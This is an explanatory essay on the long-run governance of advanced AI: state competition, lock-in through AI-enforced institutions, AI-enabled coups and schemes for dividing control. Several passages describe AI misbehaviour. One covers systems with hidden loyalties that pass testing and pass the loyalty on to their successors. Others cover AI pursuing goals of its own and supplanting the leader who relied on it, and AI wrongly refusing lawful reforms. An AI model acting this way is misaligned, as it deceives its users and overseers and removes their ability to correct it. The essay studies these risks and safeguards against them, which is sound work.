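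These numbers are only illustrative, and Levine and Modica's model isn't about AI, but they show how the same competition could make generosity an advantage now and a disadvantage later. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a similar reversal. Peaceful competition has been a major source of human progress, but this could change once governments, cultures and economies no longer need people to take part.

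Liam Patell, of the research organisation GovAI, replied to MacInnes at the workshop using evolutionary game theory, which studies how strategies spread when the more successful ones multiply. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he argued that under some conditions, such as when only two states compete, there can be equilibria that preserve citizens' welfare. In an equilibrium, no state gains by changing its behaviour alone.

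A repeated game, which is simpler than an evolutionary model, shows how that could work. Suppose each of two governments gets 5 points a year while both protect their citizens. If one strips away protections to build up its army, it gets 7 that year and the other gets nothing. The other then does the same, and both get 2 a year from then on. Let *δ* be the weight a government gives to next year compared with this year. Protecting citizens is the better choice if

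5/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 7 + 2*δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which works out as *δ* ≥ 0.4. So even fairly impatient governments would keep protecting their citizens, as long as each expected the other to respond in kind. Both could equally get stuck in the harsh outcome, since neither would gain by becoming generous alone.

The good outcome depends on assumptions that AI could undermine. The rival must notice the change and survive long enough to respond. If one year's advantage were enough to defeat it for good, the aggressor would get 7 every year, and even a very patient government would have no reason to hold back. The governments must also value their citizens' welfare. In the game, that value is part of the 5 points. A ruler who neither needed his people nor cared about them would not have that reason for restraint.

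The arrangement is more fragile when it involves more states. If each state has a 5 per cent chance per decade of breaking it, through a coup or a misjudgement, and one breach is enough to set off the rest, the arrangement has a 90 per cent chance of lasting the decade with two states but only a 36 per cent chance with twenty. Historical evidence suggests pressure also grows with the number of serious rivals. *Technological Change and the International System* finds that over the past two hundred years countries adopted new technologies faster when power was less concentrated among states.

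Reducing the number of rivals is a risky solution, though. In Levine and Modica's *Conflict, Evolution, Hegemony, and the Power of the State*, conflict tends to end with a single dominant state when outsiders have little influence. In their simple example, that state has inefficiently high taxes, well-paid officials and low welfare. Even Patell's result concerns only welfare, and two governments could keep their people comfortable for centuries without letting them decide anything.

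### Whether aligned AI would prevent it

The main objection to this argument is that AI systems loyal to people would foresee the danger and help avert it. Carl Shulman made a similar point in his reply to Christiano. A voter's AI adviser could tell her that a new law would make elections meaningless, and help her and millions of others stop it. Systems capable of running an economy should be able to recognize such a threat.

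Kulveit and colleagues argue that society can drift away from what people want even if every AI system does what its users ask. For example, a manufacturer's system serves the manufacturer by recommending that it replace its staff, and a ministry's system serves the minister by making protests easier to control. Even institutions that foresee the combined result still have to compete. Limits on AI also cost firms money, which gives them a reason to evade the limits. And if only some countries adopt limits, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence.

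This is a good answer if AI systems only carry out separate instructions. It's less convincing if they also help people reach agreements and check that others keep them, because the failure to agree traps the manufacturer and the minister. Kulveit and colleagues partly accept this. They recommend developing AI delegates to argue for people's interests and better tools for forecasting and collective bargaining, though they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

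If companies and governments have much better loyal systems than citizens do, good advice may widen the gap between them. An adviser also can't restore leverage that people have already lost. A warning would be most useful while employers still need workers and soldiers can still refuse orders, but if wages are rising then, as in the simplified model, many people may see no reason to act on it.

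## What makes an arrangement last, and when permanence is a danger

Even if people act on the warning in time and set up an arrangement that keeps them in charge, it still has to survive wars, coups, new technology and generations who don't remember why anyone wanted it. If it has the same chance *p* of collapsing every year, its chance of surviving *t* years is (1 − *p*)ᵗ.

| Yearly chance of collapse | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives 10,000 years |
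|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

An arrangement with a 0.1 per cent risk of failing each year would probably outlive everyone who set it up, but it would probably not last 1,000 years. Real risks also change over time. If the risk were 1 per cent a year for the first 50 years and 0.01 per cent a year after that, the arrangement would have a 55 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years, and most of the danger would come in the first 50.

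AI could make the early period less stable. In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that wars and shifts of power come largely from social and technological change, which AI could greatly speed up. If ten years' worth of upheaval happened every year, an institution's yearly risk of ending would rise from 0.1 to about 1 per cent, and its chance of lasting a century would fall from 90 to 37 per cent. People who only wanted to stay safe and keep their influence for the rest of their lives would then have a reason to make their institutions much more stable.

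### How AI could make institutions last

Finnveden and his co-authors argue that with AGI, people could build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any person. They say much less about whether anyone will build such institutions.

Past regimes fell for reasons that might not apply to such an institution. Foreign armies destroyed some. Nazi Germany, which Hitler claimed would last a thousand years, lasted 12, and the Spanish and their native allies conquered the Aztec empire after about a century. Other regimes changed when a leader died and the successor had different ideas, or when a technology such as printing helped new beliefs spread. Soldiers and officials also overthrew governments, or stood aside while others did. A world government would have no foreign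 enemies, AI systems wouldn't grow old, and loyal AI soldiers wouldn't stand aside.

These causes may not have mattered equally. *AGI and Lock-in* cites one scholar who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. It also cites an analysis that found the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

To last, an institution would first have to preserve its goals. The founders of a state can write a constitution, but later readers disagree about what it means and can't ask them. With AGI, the founders could spend years explaining their views to an AI system, store it, and let later generations ask it about cases nobody had imagined. Copying protects the stored information. If each copy of a passage independently has a 1 per cent chance of damage, the chance that most copies are damaged is 0.03 per cent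 with three copies and about one in 80 million with nine.

The institution would also need AI systems that kept pursuing those goals. This is harder, because a system has to learn as it works, and learning might change what it values. The institution could regularly reset its systems to a tested state. For a difficult decision, it could start several fresh copies of the original system, brief each one differently, and follow the majority. If some line of argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from pursuing it. In the extreme, it could halt philosophy and technological progress.

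A majority vote among copies of an AI corrects random drift, but if every copy has the same weakness, they will all go wrong together. Finnveden and his co-authors say they can't identify and rule out every source of drift, and they are less confident about this step in their argument than about the others.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent outsiders and disasters from destroying it. The paper cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that natural disasters have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse this century. At that rate, humanity has a 99.9 per cent chance of avoiding both for the next 1,000 years, but only a 37 per cent chance of avoiding them for a million. AI systems would be sturdier, since they don't catch diseases and could run on nuclear power if dust from an asteroid blocked the sun. An asteroid could therefore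 kill most of the people the institution was meant to serve while leaving the institution intact.

An institution with more loyal AI systems than there are human beings could protect itself from people by assigning a system to watch each one. According to the paper, this is far more than it would need. Stopping others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival of similar strength, or leaving for unclaimed parts of space might be enough. The main uncertainty is computer security, because hacks might do more damage in a world with such centralised power than in a divided one.

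The argument assumes that AI systems can be reliably aligned with the institution's goals, which nobody knows how to do yet, and that the institution has uncontested military and economic dominance, perhaps because most of the world's powers agreed to create it. It doesn't assume superintelligence. Dominance seems the more worrying of the two assumptions for anyone hoping to preserve a free society, because it removes the rivals who might otherwise force the institution to change. If both hold, Finnveden and his co-authors think it is more likely than not that a society could stay stable for trillions of years, unless it meets aliens.

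### When nobody can correct a mistake

Lock-in is a state of affairs so stable that later generations cannot change it. *AGI and Lock-in* defines it a little differently, as a sharp fall in uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. By that definition, a society that has thought hard about slavery and will almost certainly never bring it back has locked in abolition, even if it could still vote to reverse it. People in that society still have effective authority, unless AI systems would stop them from acting on a change of mind.

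Lawmakers have tried to bind later generations before. The United States Constitution barred any amendment before 1808 that would let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That clause protected a terrible injustice, but it expired, and Congress banned the trade from the first day it could. If loyal AI systems had enforced a clause with no expiry date, a later majority might never have been able to end the trade.

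Allowing amendments has its own risk, because someone could use the procedure to seize control. Suppose the founders of an arrangement have a 20 per cent chance of writing a grave mistake into it. If nobody can change the arrangement, people would have to live with that mistake forever. If people can amend it, they can fix the mistake, but suppose there is also a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a would-be dictator uses the procedure to take power for good. The chance of a takeover is then about 10 per cent over a century and 63 per cent over 1,000 years. If both outcomes are equally bad, the amendable arrangement is safer for about 220 years, or about 2,200 years if better safeguards cut the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent.

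A possible compromise is to make an institution stable against everything except a few approved sources of change, such as voting or moral reflection. For example, the AI systems at a water authority could guarantee that three board votes always redirect the crews, and refuse any order to abolish the vote, while leaving every plan for the pipes open to change. The board would have effective authority as long as the systems upheld that guarantee.

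Somebody would still have to decide who gets a vote. An AI system built in 1900 to preserve British democracy exactly as it stood would have kept excluding women from parliamentary elections. The founders could let voters extend the franchise, but the existing voters might refuse to share their power.

People might also lock in an arrangement without ever choosing to. An institution could invest enough to last a few decades, then use that time to make itself last for centuries, and so on. People would have many chances to reconsider, but there may never be a single permanent decision for them to object to.

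### Whether good values can compete

Most arrangements would not begin with uncontested dominance, so they would also have to compete. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher who writes about the risks of advanced AI, examined this problem in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He assumes that human workers will eventually lose to AI in nearly every job, and asks whether human values could still do well if AI systems worked on their behalf.

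Some competition leaves everyone worse off. In an arms race, both sides would rather have smaller arsenals and spend the savings on something else. They can agree to cut their arsenals if each can trust the other to keep the agreement. AI might help secure such agreements. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests that states with different values could jointly build AI systems committed to a compromise and give those systems the power to enforce it.

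Carlsmith is more worried about rivals who gain from competition that hurts everyone else. He starts from Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which is roughly that people with good values can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and so face no built-in disadvantage. For example, a society trying to make its citizens happy and an AI trying to make paperclips would both begin by gathering resources, and would differ only in how they finally used them.

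The assumption fails against what Carlsmith calls "locusts", agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Suppose two groups start with equal wealth that earns 6 per cent a year. The locusts reinvest everything, while the other group spends half its earnings on schools, art and rest, and so grows by 3 per cent. After a century, the locusts have 339 times their original wealth. The other group has 19 times its original wealth, which is about 5 per cent of the two groups' combined wealth. This can happen even if both groups have equally good AI. The second group could keep up by reinvesting everything too, but it would have to give up schools, art and rest for as long as the competition lasted.

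Good values could be a handicap in other ways. People who refuse to lie or steal may lose to people who are willing to. A society that protects frail human bodies has to defend something its rivals don't. People who stop to think may lose to people who act at once, even if those who act come to regret it. Liberal democracies have competed well for about a century, but Carlsmith considers this too short a record to show that no harsher system could beat them.

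A group that becomes 19 times richer hasn't obviously lost anything, even if its share shrinks to 5 per cent. It does lose if the locusts can take its wealth by force or outbid it for land and energy. The outcome depends partly on whether defence takes fewer resources than attack. One commenter on the talk put the chance that defence has the advantage in space at about 80 per cent, and concluded that ignoring locusts might lose only about 20 per cent of the future's value. Even if that guess is right, it depends on the huge distances between stars, so it offers little reassurance to people who share a planet and its power supply with a fast-growing rival.

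Coordination doesn't help against locusts, since they like the outcome everyone else wants to avoid. The usual answer is to restrict competition, for example by banning the creation of them or by limiting growth, military build-up or the settlement of space. Somebody must enforce these limits, a prospect Carlsmith calls scary. The enforcers could become tyrants, or just incompetent monopolists who stop anyone from trying something new. They would also need enough foresight to recognise a dangerous rival before it was strong enough to resist them.

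People could instead accept unrestricted competition and hope for a good result. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, so if all intelligent, self-reflective minds are conscious, their world would at least contain consciousness. It might even be as varied as an ecosystem. Carlsmith takes this possibility seriously but thinks such a world could well be terrible, and that the best futures would require a good deal of restriction.

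Carlsmith's locust example is deliberately extreme, and he acknowledges that he could choose whichever possible rival most damages the assumption. Nobody has to fight every imaginable set of values, and an audience member suggested allowing all values except those of locusts. But Carlsmith also sees a constant pull toward the locusts' values, because anyone who starts to value power for its own sake may gain an advantage. When another audience member compared his conclusion to the targeted limits that liberal democracies have placed on capitalism, he said his view wasn't far from that.

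### Viatopia and the long reflection

People could try to avoid permanent mistakes by building a society that is good at working out which future to aim for, without choosing that future now. The philosopher William MacAskill calls this "viatopia". *Viatopia* (2026), written for the research organisation Forethought, defines it as a stage at which society is heading for a "near-best" future, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to lost travellers climbing to higher ground before choosing a route.

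MacAskill contrasts this with utopianism, which aims for a chosen ideal society and has a bad record, and with solving the most urgent problems one at a time. He thinks the second approach gives too little guidance when many huge problems arrive together, for instance on whether to speed up AI to cure diseases or slow it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

His provisional list of what such a society needs includes material abundance, scientific knowledge, very low risk of catastrophe, and the ability to trade and avoid war. It also includes keeping many futures possible, helping people reflect on their values, and enough stability that nobody can easily overturn these conditions. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* similarly recommends delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path, including by preventing autocracy after AGI.

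The idea of viatopia grew out of the "long reflection", an earlier proposal by MacAskill and Ord. Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then debate what a flourishing society would be before committing itself. MacAskill now treats this as only one form viatopia might take, and he thinks the reflection might not need to last long if superintelligence helps.

MacAskill's precise definition of a viatopia is permissive. In *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (2026), a version of the essay with notes, he calls a society a viatopia if its expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. If the best feasible outcome is worth 100, a society with a 60 per cent chance of reaching it and a 40 per cent chance of ending up with nothing would qualify, but one certain to reach 40 would not.

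The definition also doesn't require that most people have any say. A benevolent dictatorship likely to lead somewhere excellent could qualify. MacAskill allows for the view that a future reached through a dictator's seizure of power can't be near-best, however pleasant it is, but people who judge only by results have no such reason to exclude that future. David Mathers, commenting on the essay, noticed that it doesn't mention concentration of power or wealth. He also asked why people who are bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. MacAskill's comparison with high ground partly answers this, since a traveller can recognise a hill without knowing the way home. The comparison is more convincing for goals like avoiding war than for ones like designing fair debates.

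Another commenter, Wei Dai, pressed that point, arguing that people disagree so strongly about which arguments are better that they can't easily agree on a process in which better arguments win. He thinks agreement would take a breakthrough in understanding how to do philosophy that convinced everyone. He also suspects that people often adopt moral views to gain status, which more debate wouldn't fix. If he is right, whoever designed the process of reflection could strongly influence its result by setting the agenda.

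A commenter called Simon suggested that markets could achieve much of this if governments prevented monopolies and taxed harmful side effects. Ord replied that even a perfect market guarantees only that nobody can gain without someone else losing, which could still leave billions of people in poverty. Simon agreed that large transfers of wealth might be necessary.

Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* disputes the broader assumption that a theorist can work out which future is best. It criticises another of MacAskill's essays, but the objection also applies to the term "near-best". Drawing on the philosophers John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper, it argues that people discover what is worth wanting by living in different ways, so nobody can calculate the answer in advance. Charbel Raphael, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, likewise favours many local experiments and doubts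 that shared values usually come from design. Viatopia could include such experiments, and MacAskill mentions earlier proposals for many communities that people are free to leave. But if the communities compete, the fastest-growing one may not be the best to live in.

It is also unclear whether the public would support a pause for reflection. *Viatopia and Buy-In* argues that most people are content once their needs are met, so abundance could keep them satisfied while society gradually became more reflective. That might make the transition peaceful, but contented people may be slow to notice that they have lost the power to make decisions.

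### The state of the proposals

In July 2025, Carlsmith gave a shorter version of his talk at the workshop where MacInnes and Patell debated competition between states. David Duvenaud, an organiser of the workshop and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, told the Schwartz Reisman Institute afterwards that nobody had yet proposed "any especially plausible trajectory in which human interests are respected post-AGI". He feared the event would suggest that experts were calmly handling the situation. Speakers did offer partial ideas, including AI delegates, limits on autonomous AI and decentralised technology. Duvenaud's view is one researcher's opinion, given after he had heard a full day of talks.

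The third workshop in the series, planned for Berkeley in May 2026, had a more constructive programme. *Upcoming Workshop on Post-AGI Civilizational Equilibria* announced talks by Christiano on "A typical, reasonably-good future", by David Dalrymple on "The Flourishing Coalition" and by David Krueger on how to pause AGI. It also raised the question of whether any stable outcomes preserve human values when those values don't help anyone compete. This is still Carlsmith's question, and talk titles alone can't show whether anyone has answered it.

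### Five tests for a long-run arrangement

The arguments about competition, lock-in and lost authority suggest five questions to ask of any proposal. The examples show how an arrangement could fail each one.

| Question | An example of failure |
|---|---|
| Does it survive competition? | A country keeps people in charge of its firms, and foreign rivals take their customers |
| Does it resist capture by a few? | One company can secretly instruct the AI systems that count the votes |
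| Does it leave people able to judge what is done? | The only account of the AI systems' work comes from those systems |
| Does it allow correction? | Voters can reject a plan, but nobody is able to carry out another |
| Does it include most people? | Shareholders can change the plan, but residents can't |

An arrangement that does well on one test may do badly on another. The dominant institution described in *AGI and Lock-in* would have no competitors, but if a small group set its goals, it could fail the other four tests. A loose federation of self-governing towns might pass those four but lose to a neighbour that put all its resources into growth.

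Failing the test of correction can also do more harm than failing the test of inclusion. When an arrangement excludes half the population but can be corrected, people can campaign to extend the vote, as British women did. Without a way to make corrections, even an arrangement that includes everyone could keep a mistake from its first year in force for 1,000 years, long after everyone who agreed to the arrangement has died.

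## How control can pass to a few people, and how it could be divided

When a water board loses control over which pipes the crews replace, that control may pass to a few people, such as a general manager who privately instructs the AI system, or to the system itself, if it pursues a goal that nobody meant to give it. The board may also lose control without anyone else gaining it. If every water authority has to match the costs of the cheapest one, they could all end up with a repair schedule that no board, manager or AI system would have chosen.

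These cases need different remedies. The board can restrain a manager by letting other people see his instructions and block them. If the system has a goal of its own, engineers have to retrain it or switch it off. Neither remedy relieves the cost pressure, but the authorities could by agreeing on a minimum standard of repair. A remedy for one problem can worsen another. A perfectly obedient system gives a scheming manager more power, and an agreement between authorities needs an enforcer, who may become too powerful.

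A leader who seized power using AI systems might later lose it to them if they had goals of their own. He would have to trust them with work he couldn't check, and he would have few people left to watch them.

### When competition decides

In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi defines an "evolutionary future" as one in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His example is the spread of farming. Early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases than hunter-gatherers, but they got more food from the same land, so their communities grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. People in the Stone Age had no way to coordinate to prevent this.

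According to Assadi, any of three conditions could prevent such a future. A world government could ban harmful practices that give an advantage, states could work together closely enough to do the same, or defence could become so much easier than attack that communities could ignore their rivals. If competition decides the future whenever all three are missing, the probability that it does so is at least

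(1 − *g*)(1 − *c*)(1 − *d*)

Here *g* is the chance of a world government, *c* the chance of strong coordination without one, and *d* the chance of a strong defensive advantage if there is neither. With chances of 30, 40 and 50 per cent, the result is 21 per cent. If the three chances were equal, each would have to be about 79 per cent to bring the result below 1 per cent. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but he thinks people need very confident beliefs to dismiss the possibility.

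Modern states often accept a competitive disadvantage. Assadi gives the example of many countries restricting nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, although nuclear power is generally safer and more of it could help their economies. In his view, states can do this because most societies are now well above subsistence and technology changes too quickly for competition to eliminate disadvantageous practices, but he suspects this freedom is temporary. He also leaves open whether a future that nobody chose would be bad.

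### How AI can replace cooperation

Suppose 100 officials and soldiers hold posts in which they could stop a ruler from cancelling an election, and each has a 5 per cent chance of refusing to cooperate. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6 per cent. If obedient AI systems take over 90 of those posts, that chance rises to 0.95¹⁰, or 60 per cent. Real soldiers watch what others do, so their refusals are not independent, but replacing most of the people would still remove most of the opportunities for someone to refuse.

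*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to take power illegitimately. It identifies three main risk factors: AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties in AI systems, and exclusive access to the strongest systems.

A government that replaces soldiers and officials with AI might openly build the systems to obey one leader, since a chain of command normally ends with one person. The safeguard is to make the systems follow the law and the institution's rules, and to require several people to authorise sensitive orders.

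An AI system with a hidden loyalty seems to serve its users but serves someone else, such as an executive at the company that trained it. An army could test the system and deploy it without discovering the loyalty. If AI systems help build their successors, they could pass the loyalty on. Outside auditors who examine both the models and the way companies train them might detect a hidden loyalty, and good internal security would make it harder for one person acting alone to tamper with a model.

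Buying from several companies would also help, though only to a point. If each company's systems have an independent 5 per cent chance of having a secret loyalty, an army with one supplier has a 5 per cent chance that all its systems are compromised. With three suppliers, that chance falls to about 0.01 per cent, but the chance that at least one supplier's systems are compromised rises to 14 per cent, and one compromised supplier might be enough if its systems ran the army's communications.

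A few people with exclusive access to AI far stronger than anyone else's could use it to make plans, hack computers or design weapons, perhaps before others knew it existed. The safeguard is to disclose what new systems can do and to give legislatures, courts and other independent bodies access to comparable ones.

### Preparing the ground without a plot

These conditions can develop without anyone planning a coup. Each ministry might adopt AI to save money, and after ten years the government might employ few people who could refuse an order. A leader who came to power then could rule without much cooperation from others.

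The Stimson Center's *Don’t Tread on Me* describes American cases in which software has already made official power harder to challenge. Some courts use COMPAS, a tool whose workings are a trade secret, to forecast whether an offender will commit another crime. The Wisconsin Supreme Court acknowledged that the tool was opaque but rejected a claim that its use violated due process. In Florida, police repeatedly visited residents whom software had flagged as likely offenders, and fined some of them for things like overgrown grass. A former officer said the policy was to "make their lives miserable until they move or sue". A lawsuit stopped the programme in 2024.

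Human officers carried out those visits, so having people in the chain of command does not guarantee that anyone will refuse. But people can also talk afterwards, as the former officer did. If an AI system had picked the residents and issued the fines itself, reporters would have had fewer people to ask.

The Stimson Center wants federal law to require an identifiable official to review each life-altering decision and record the reasons. That would help people appeal, but it would do little to restrain a ruler if the officials signed whatever the system produced.

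Delegation also gives influence to whoever shapes the AI's character. MacAskill told Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that he expects people to hand over more and more decisions to AI, while a handful of companies determine how the systems use their discretion. Such a company could affect how millions of voters and officials think about an issue by changing how its AI responds to them, even if the company only wanted a more agreeable product.

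### Who holds advanced AI in 2026

Computing power, or compute, is the easiest part of this to count. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google alone held around 25 per cent of the compute sold since 2022. Epoch AI's data don't include every owner.

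The companies that own AI compute aren't always the ones that use it. OpenAI is not among those five owners, but it is one of the five top developers covered in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which tracks who uses compute. Epoch AI notes elsewhere that most AI compute probably doesn't go to frontier AI, the most capable systems. So the companies that build frontier models control less of the world's compute than their prominence suggests, though the owners might be able to redirect much more to them.

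The United States and China account for nearly all the estimated compute used to train frontier models, according to Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, which uses Epoch's database of notable models, with data to August 2026.

Access can be narrower than ownership, and it can change within days. In June 2026 the Trump administration barred foreign nationals from using two new Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company took both offline. Two weeks later the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers. The same day, OpenAI said that only administration-approved customers could use its new GPT-5.6 Sol (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Associated Press). OpenAI expected wider availability within weeks and said such a process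 shouldn't become the long-term default.

The administration had an ordinary reason for caution, because Anthropic had warned that Mythos was good at finding software flaws that criminals could exploit. But a government that can restrict access to a dangerous tool can also keep it from its opponents. An executive order signed that month set up a framework for officials to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, though O'Brien notes that it described companies' participation as voluntary.

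### Countries on the periphery

Most countries have no company that builds frontier AI, so they can't tax one or regulate it at home. In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, Leicht argues that people in these countries face bigger risks than American workers, who can at least vote for a government with power over the AI companies. They would feel AI's effects through cyberattacks and cheaper competing products, even if their own firms couldn't use the best systems.

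Leicht gives three reasons why American companies and officials might favour domestic customers: they worry about misuse, they may not have enough computing capacity for everyone, and rivals can copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic first released Mythos in April 2026 to selected partners, none of them firms or governments outside the United States. By late May, a few American firms had a two-month head start. Leicht accepts that it isn't yet clear how much such a lead matters. Because a good system is of little use against a better one, the lead would matter most where AI systems compete directly, as in cyber defence or financial trading.

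A country could respond by protecting its own AI industry, but Leicht thinks this would leave its firms with worse tools, so more and more of them would need protection. South Korea and Taiwan once sheltered their industries and later returned to world markets, but they were growing faster than the rest of the world. An ageing country that fell further behind each year would find it harder to reopen. Its people might still live well by today's standards, but they would have little influence over the countries that led in AI.

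He recommends that these countries bargain for access, for example by offering sites and electricity for American data centres, and build up industries the AI economy will need, such as chip equipment or precision manufacturing. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) similarly argues that middle powers can compete, and even lead, in adapting frontier AI to their governments and economies. This could make a country richer, but Leicht admits that it means depending deeply on foreign technology. A country that uses foreign AI well still has little effective authority if the supplier can withdraw it.

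Reed reports that Leicht has also estimated the cost of a plan for allied democracies to build their own frontier models at about $500 billion over four years. That is $125 billion a year, roughly an eighth of the nearly $1 trillion a year that Epoch AI says the world now invests in AI. The countries could probably afford it, but they would be joining the race that makes AI hard to restrain.

### Coordination against dispersal

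Setting common standards or slowing AI development to stop harmful competition usually requires an enforcer, who could become the tyrant Carlsmith worries about. Spreading AI widely gives people the means to resist a ruler, but it also adds competitors and makes misuse more likely. MacAskill acknowledged "a huge tension" between these aims when Wiblin asked how someone worried about power grabs could also propose a joint AI project led by the United States.

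He said that some people who worry about catastrophe favour very few powerful actors, perhaps only one, and he didn't think this view was insane. But he expects any single actor to have mistaken values. The people who win total power are often ruthless, and stop hearing the criticism that might improve their ideas. He thinks any one democracy has a reasonable chance of becoming authoritarian during the transition to advanced AI, but that five are unlikely to all do so.

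To illustrate the trade-off, suppose each holder of the strongest AI has a 1 per cent chance per decade of causing a catastrophe with it and a 20 per cent chance of turning authoritarian, and that what happens to one holder doesn't affect the others.

| Number of holders | At least one causes a catastrophe | All turn authoritarian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 20% |
| 2 | 2% | 4% |
| 5 | 5% | 0.03% |
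| 20 | 18% | practically 0 |
| 100 | 63% | practically 0 |

On these numbers, five holders are much safer than either one or 100. But racing could make each holder more careless. If it raised each holder's chance of causing a catastrophe from 1 to 5 per cent, the chance that at least one of the five would cause one would be 23 per cent, more than the single holder's combined risks. Democracies may also fail together, and one authoritarian holder might be able to defeat the rest. So the case for a handful of holders depends on whether they can trust one another enough not to race.

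### Ways to divide control

Most proposals for dividing control try to get some of the benefits of both coordination and dispersal. The ratings below cover the five tests for a long-run arrangement. They are rough judgements because nobody has tried these proposals with AI that can do nearly all human work.

| Proposal | Survives competition | Resists capture | Lets people judge | Allows correction | Includes most people |
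|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of powers | Weak | Strong | Strong | Fair | Fair |
| AI that refuses unlawful orders | Fair | Fair | Weak | Fair | Depends on the law |
| Wide access | Weak | Strong | Strong | Weak | Fair |
| Defensive technology | Strong | Weak | Little effect | Fair | Fair |
| Coalition of democracies | Strong | Fair | Fair | Fair | Weak |

Under a separation of powers, different bodies would be responsible for training an AI system, writing its rules, auditing it and switching it off. Anyone trying to seize control would have to win over several of them, and the auditors would have their own source of information. Citizens would have a say if they elected some of these bodies. But every change would need more agreement, so a rival with one decision-maker could act faster, and the power to block bad changes could also be used to block corrections of old mistakes.

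In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) treat some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside people, the state and enterprises. They claim that these systems now exercise several kinds of power, including power over money, knowledge and official decisions, but not that the systems are persons. They want a federal structure in which all four actors check one another.

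That structure works only if the actors are independent of one another. An AI system that does whatever its owner wants adds to the owner's power, so counting it as a separate actor could make power look more divided than it is. If the ministry, the court and the auditor all rent the same company's model, that company may be able to influence all three. The proposal also assumes a liberal democracy with a market economy, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge.

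AI that refuses unlawful orders would restore some of the protection that soldiers and officials provide when they disobey such orders. These refusals need not interfere much with ordinary business, where unlawful orders are rare. MacAskill told Wiblin that AI could range from a fully obedient tool to a system with goals entirely its own, and that current models already refuse some requests. He would also like AI to have certain prosocial drives, but doesn't want it to promote a particular moral view.

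If AI systems are to refuse unlawful orders, someone has to define "unlawful" and train the systems to recognise it. A ruler who controls the legislature can make his orders lawful, and one who controls the training can remove the refusals. Copies of an AI system also behave much more alike than soldiers do. If 1,000 soldiers each have a 5 per cent chance of refusing an order, about 50 will probably refuse, but 1,000 copies of one system might all refuse or all obey. Outsiders can't easily tell which to expect. A system that wrongly refuses to carry out a lawful reform could also prevent voters from correcting a mistake.

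With wide access, opposition parties, courts, journalists and ordinary people could use AI about as good as the government's to check official claims and look for signs of a power grab. But access to the same model doesn't give everyone the same power, because a ministry may be able to run 10,000 copies while a newspaper can afford ten. A company or government can also withdraw the service, as happened with Fable 5.

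Publishing a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, would prevent such a withdrawal. But it would also let criminals and hostile states use the model, and nobody could undo the release. This is a strong reason to start by giving independent institutions monitored access to the most dangerous systems, even though somebody then has to choose the institutions.

Defensive technology could let communities live as they wish without having to match their rivals. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that favour defence, such as secure software and protection against pandemics. Suppose an attacker needs *k* times the defender's resources to win. A community with a share *s* of the world's resources could then hold out against everyone else combined if

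*s* > 1/(1 + *k*)

If attack takes three times the resources of defence, a community needs more than a quarter of the world's resources to be safe from everyone else combined. A country with 1 per cent would be safe only if attack took more than 99 times the resources of defence. Rivals rarely all unite against one country, so a smaller advantage for defence would often be enough.

Strong defences don't protect people from their own rulers, though, and could help a tyrant keep out anyone who might remove him. They also wouldn't stop a richer neighbour from outbidding a community for energy or materials. Some defensive tools help attackers too. For example, an AI that finds flaws in a water authority's software can help the authority repair them or help an attacker shut off the water.

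### A coalition of democracies

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (MacAskill, Forethought, 2026) sets out the most detailed plan for sharing control between countries. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would fund companies to build AGI together, and eventually superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields). Members would ban frontier AI training outside the project, which would let the project slow down at dangerous moments.

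MacAskill wants several governments involved because whoever builds AGI first may end up ruling the world. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), which he wrote with Rose Hadshar, argues that if AI quickly improved itself to superintelligence, the project that built it might be able to disarm every other power. The project's governing board would also decide whose wishes the AI served, and if the project were a private company, its chief executive might become a dictator. The argument depends on the improvement being fast and concentrated in one project, and MacAskill and Hadshar say nobody knows whether it would be.

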